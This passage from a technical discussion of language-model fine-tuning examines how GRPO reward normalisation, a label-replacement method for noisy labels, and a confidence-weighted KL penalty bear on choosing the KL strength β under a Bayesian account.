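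GRPO complicates the choice of β because it rescales rewards within each group of solutions, subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If four of eight solutions match the label, the difference in reward between a match and a mismatch grows from 1 to 2. If only one matches, it grows to about 3. A label to which the student gives low probability therefore counts for more, which is also the weakness of Objectives B and C. A β calculated from the noise rate for rewards of 0 and 1 would be too small.

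Yang and colleagues' remedy is to replace a label with the model's most common answer when that answer has been stable over training and its share of the solutions is rising. Across noise ratios from 0.1 to 0.9, this raised the average on the mathematics benchmarks by 3.6 points for unreachable wrong answers and 3.9 for reachable ones. With half the labels unreachable, the average rose from 36.1% to 44.9%, about the same as with 10% noise. As with the confidence loss, the model's answer can override the label, but the method relies on the trend during training and does not estimate how reliable the label or the answer is. The result is compatible with the Bayesian account but is not evidence for a particular β.

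*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) varied a KL penalty on an arithmetic task designed to study exploration, not noisy labels. It multiplies the penalty on each token by the pretrained model's confidence raised to a power, so the fine-tuned model can depart further from the pretrained model where the latter is unsure. The paper calls this power β, but it is not the penalty strength. Averaged over nine runs, powers from 10 to 500 did slightly better than the standard penalty, with wide error margins. Performance began to decline at 1,000 and fell drastically at 10,000.

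Such large powers make sense only because the model was extremely confident about most tokens. At a power of 500, a token keeps 61% of the penalty if the model's confidence is 0.999, but less than 1% if it is 0.99. At a power of 10,000, even a token with a confidence of 0.999 keeps almost none of the penalty.

Under the Bayesian account, this extra weighting is unnecessary when the base model is calibrated, because KL(q‖p0) already depends on the base model's confidence. Moving an answer's probability to 0.6 gives a KL penalty of 0.02 nats if the base model gave it 0.5, and 1.17 if the base model gave it 0.99. Weakening the penalty further on uncertain tokens could still help a model explore, or compensate for a base model's poor calibration on uncertain predictions.
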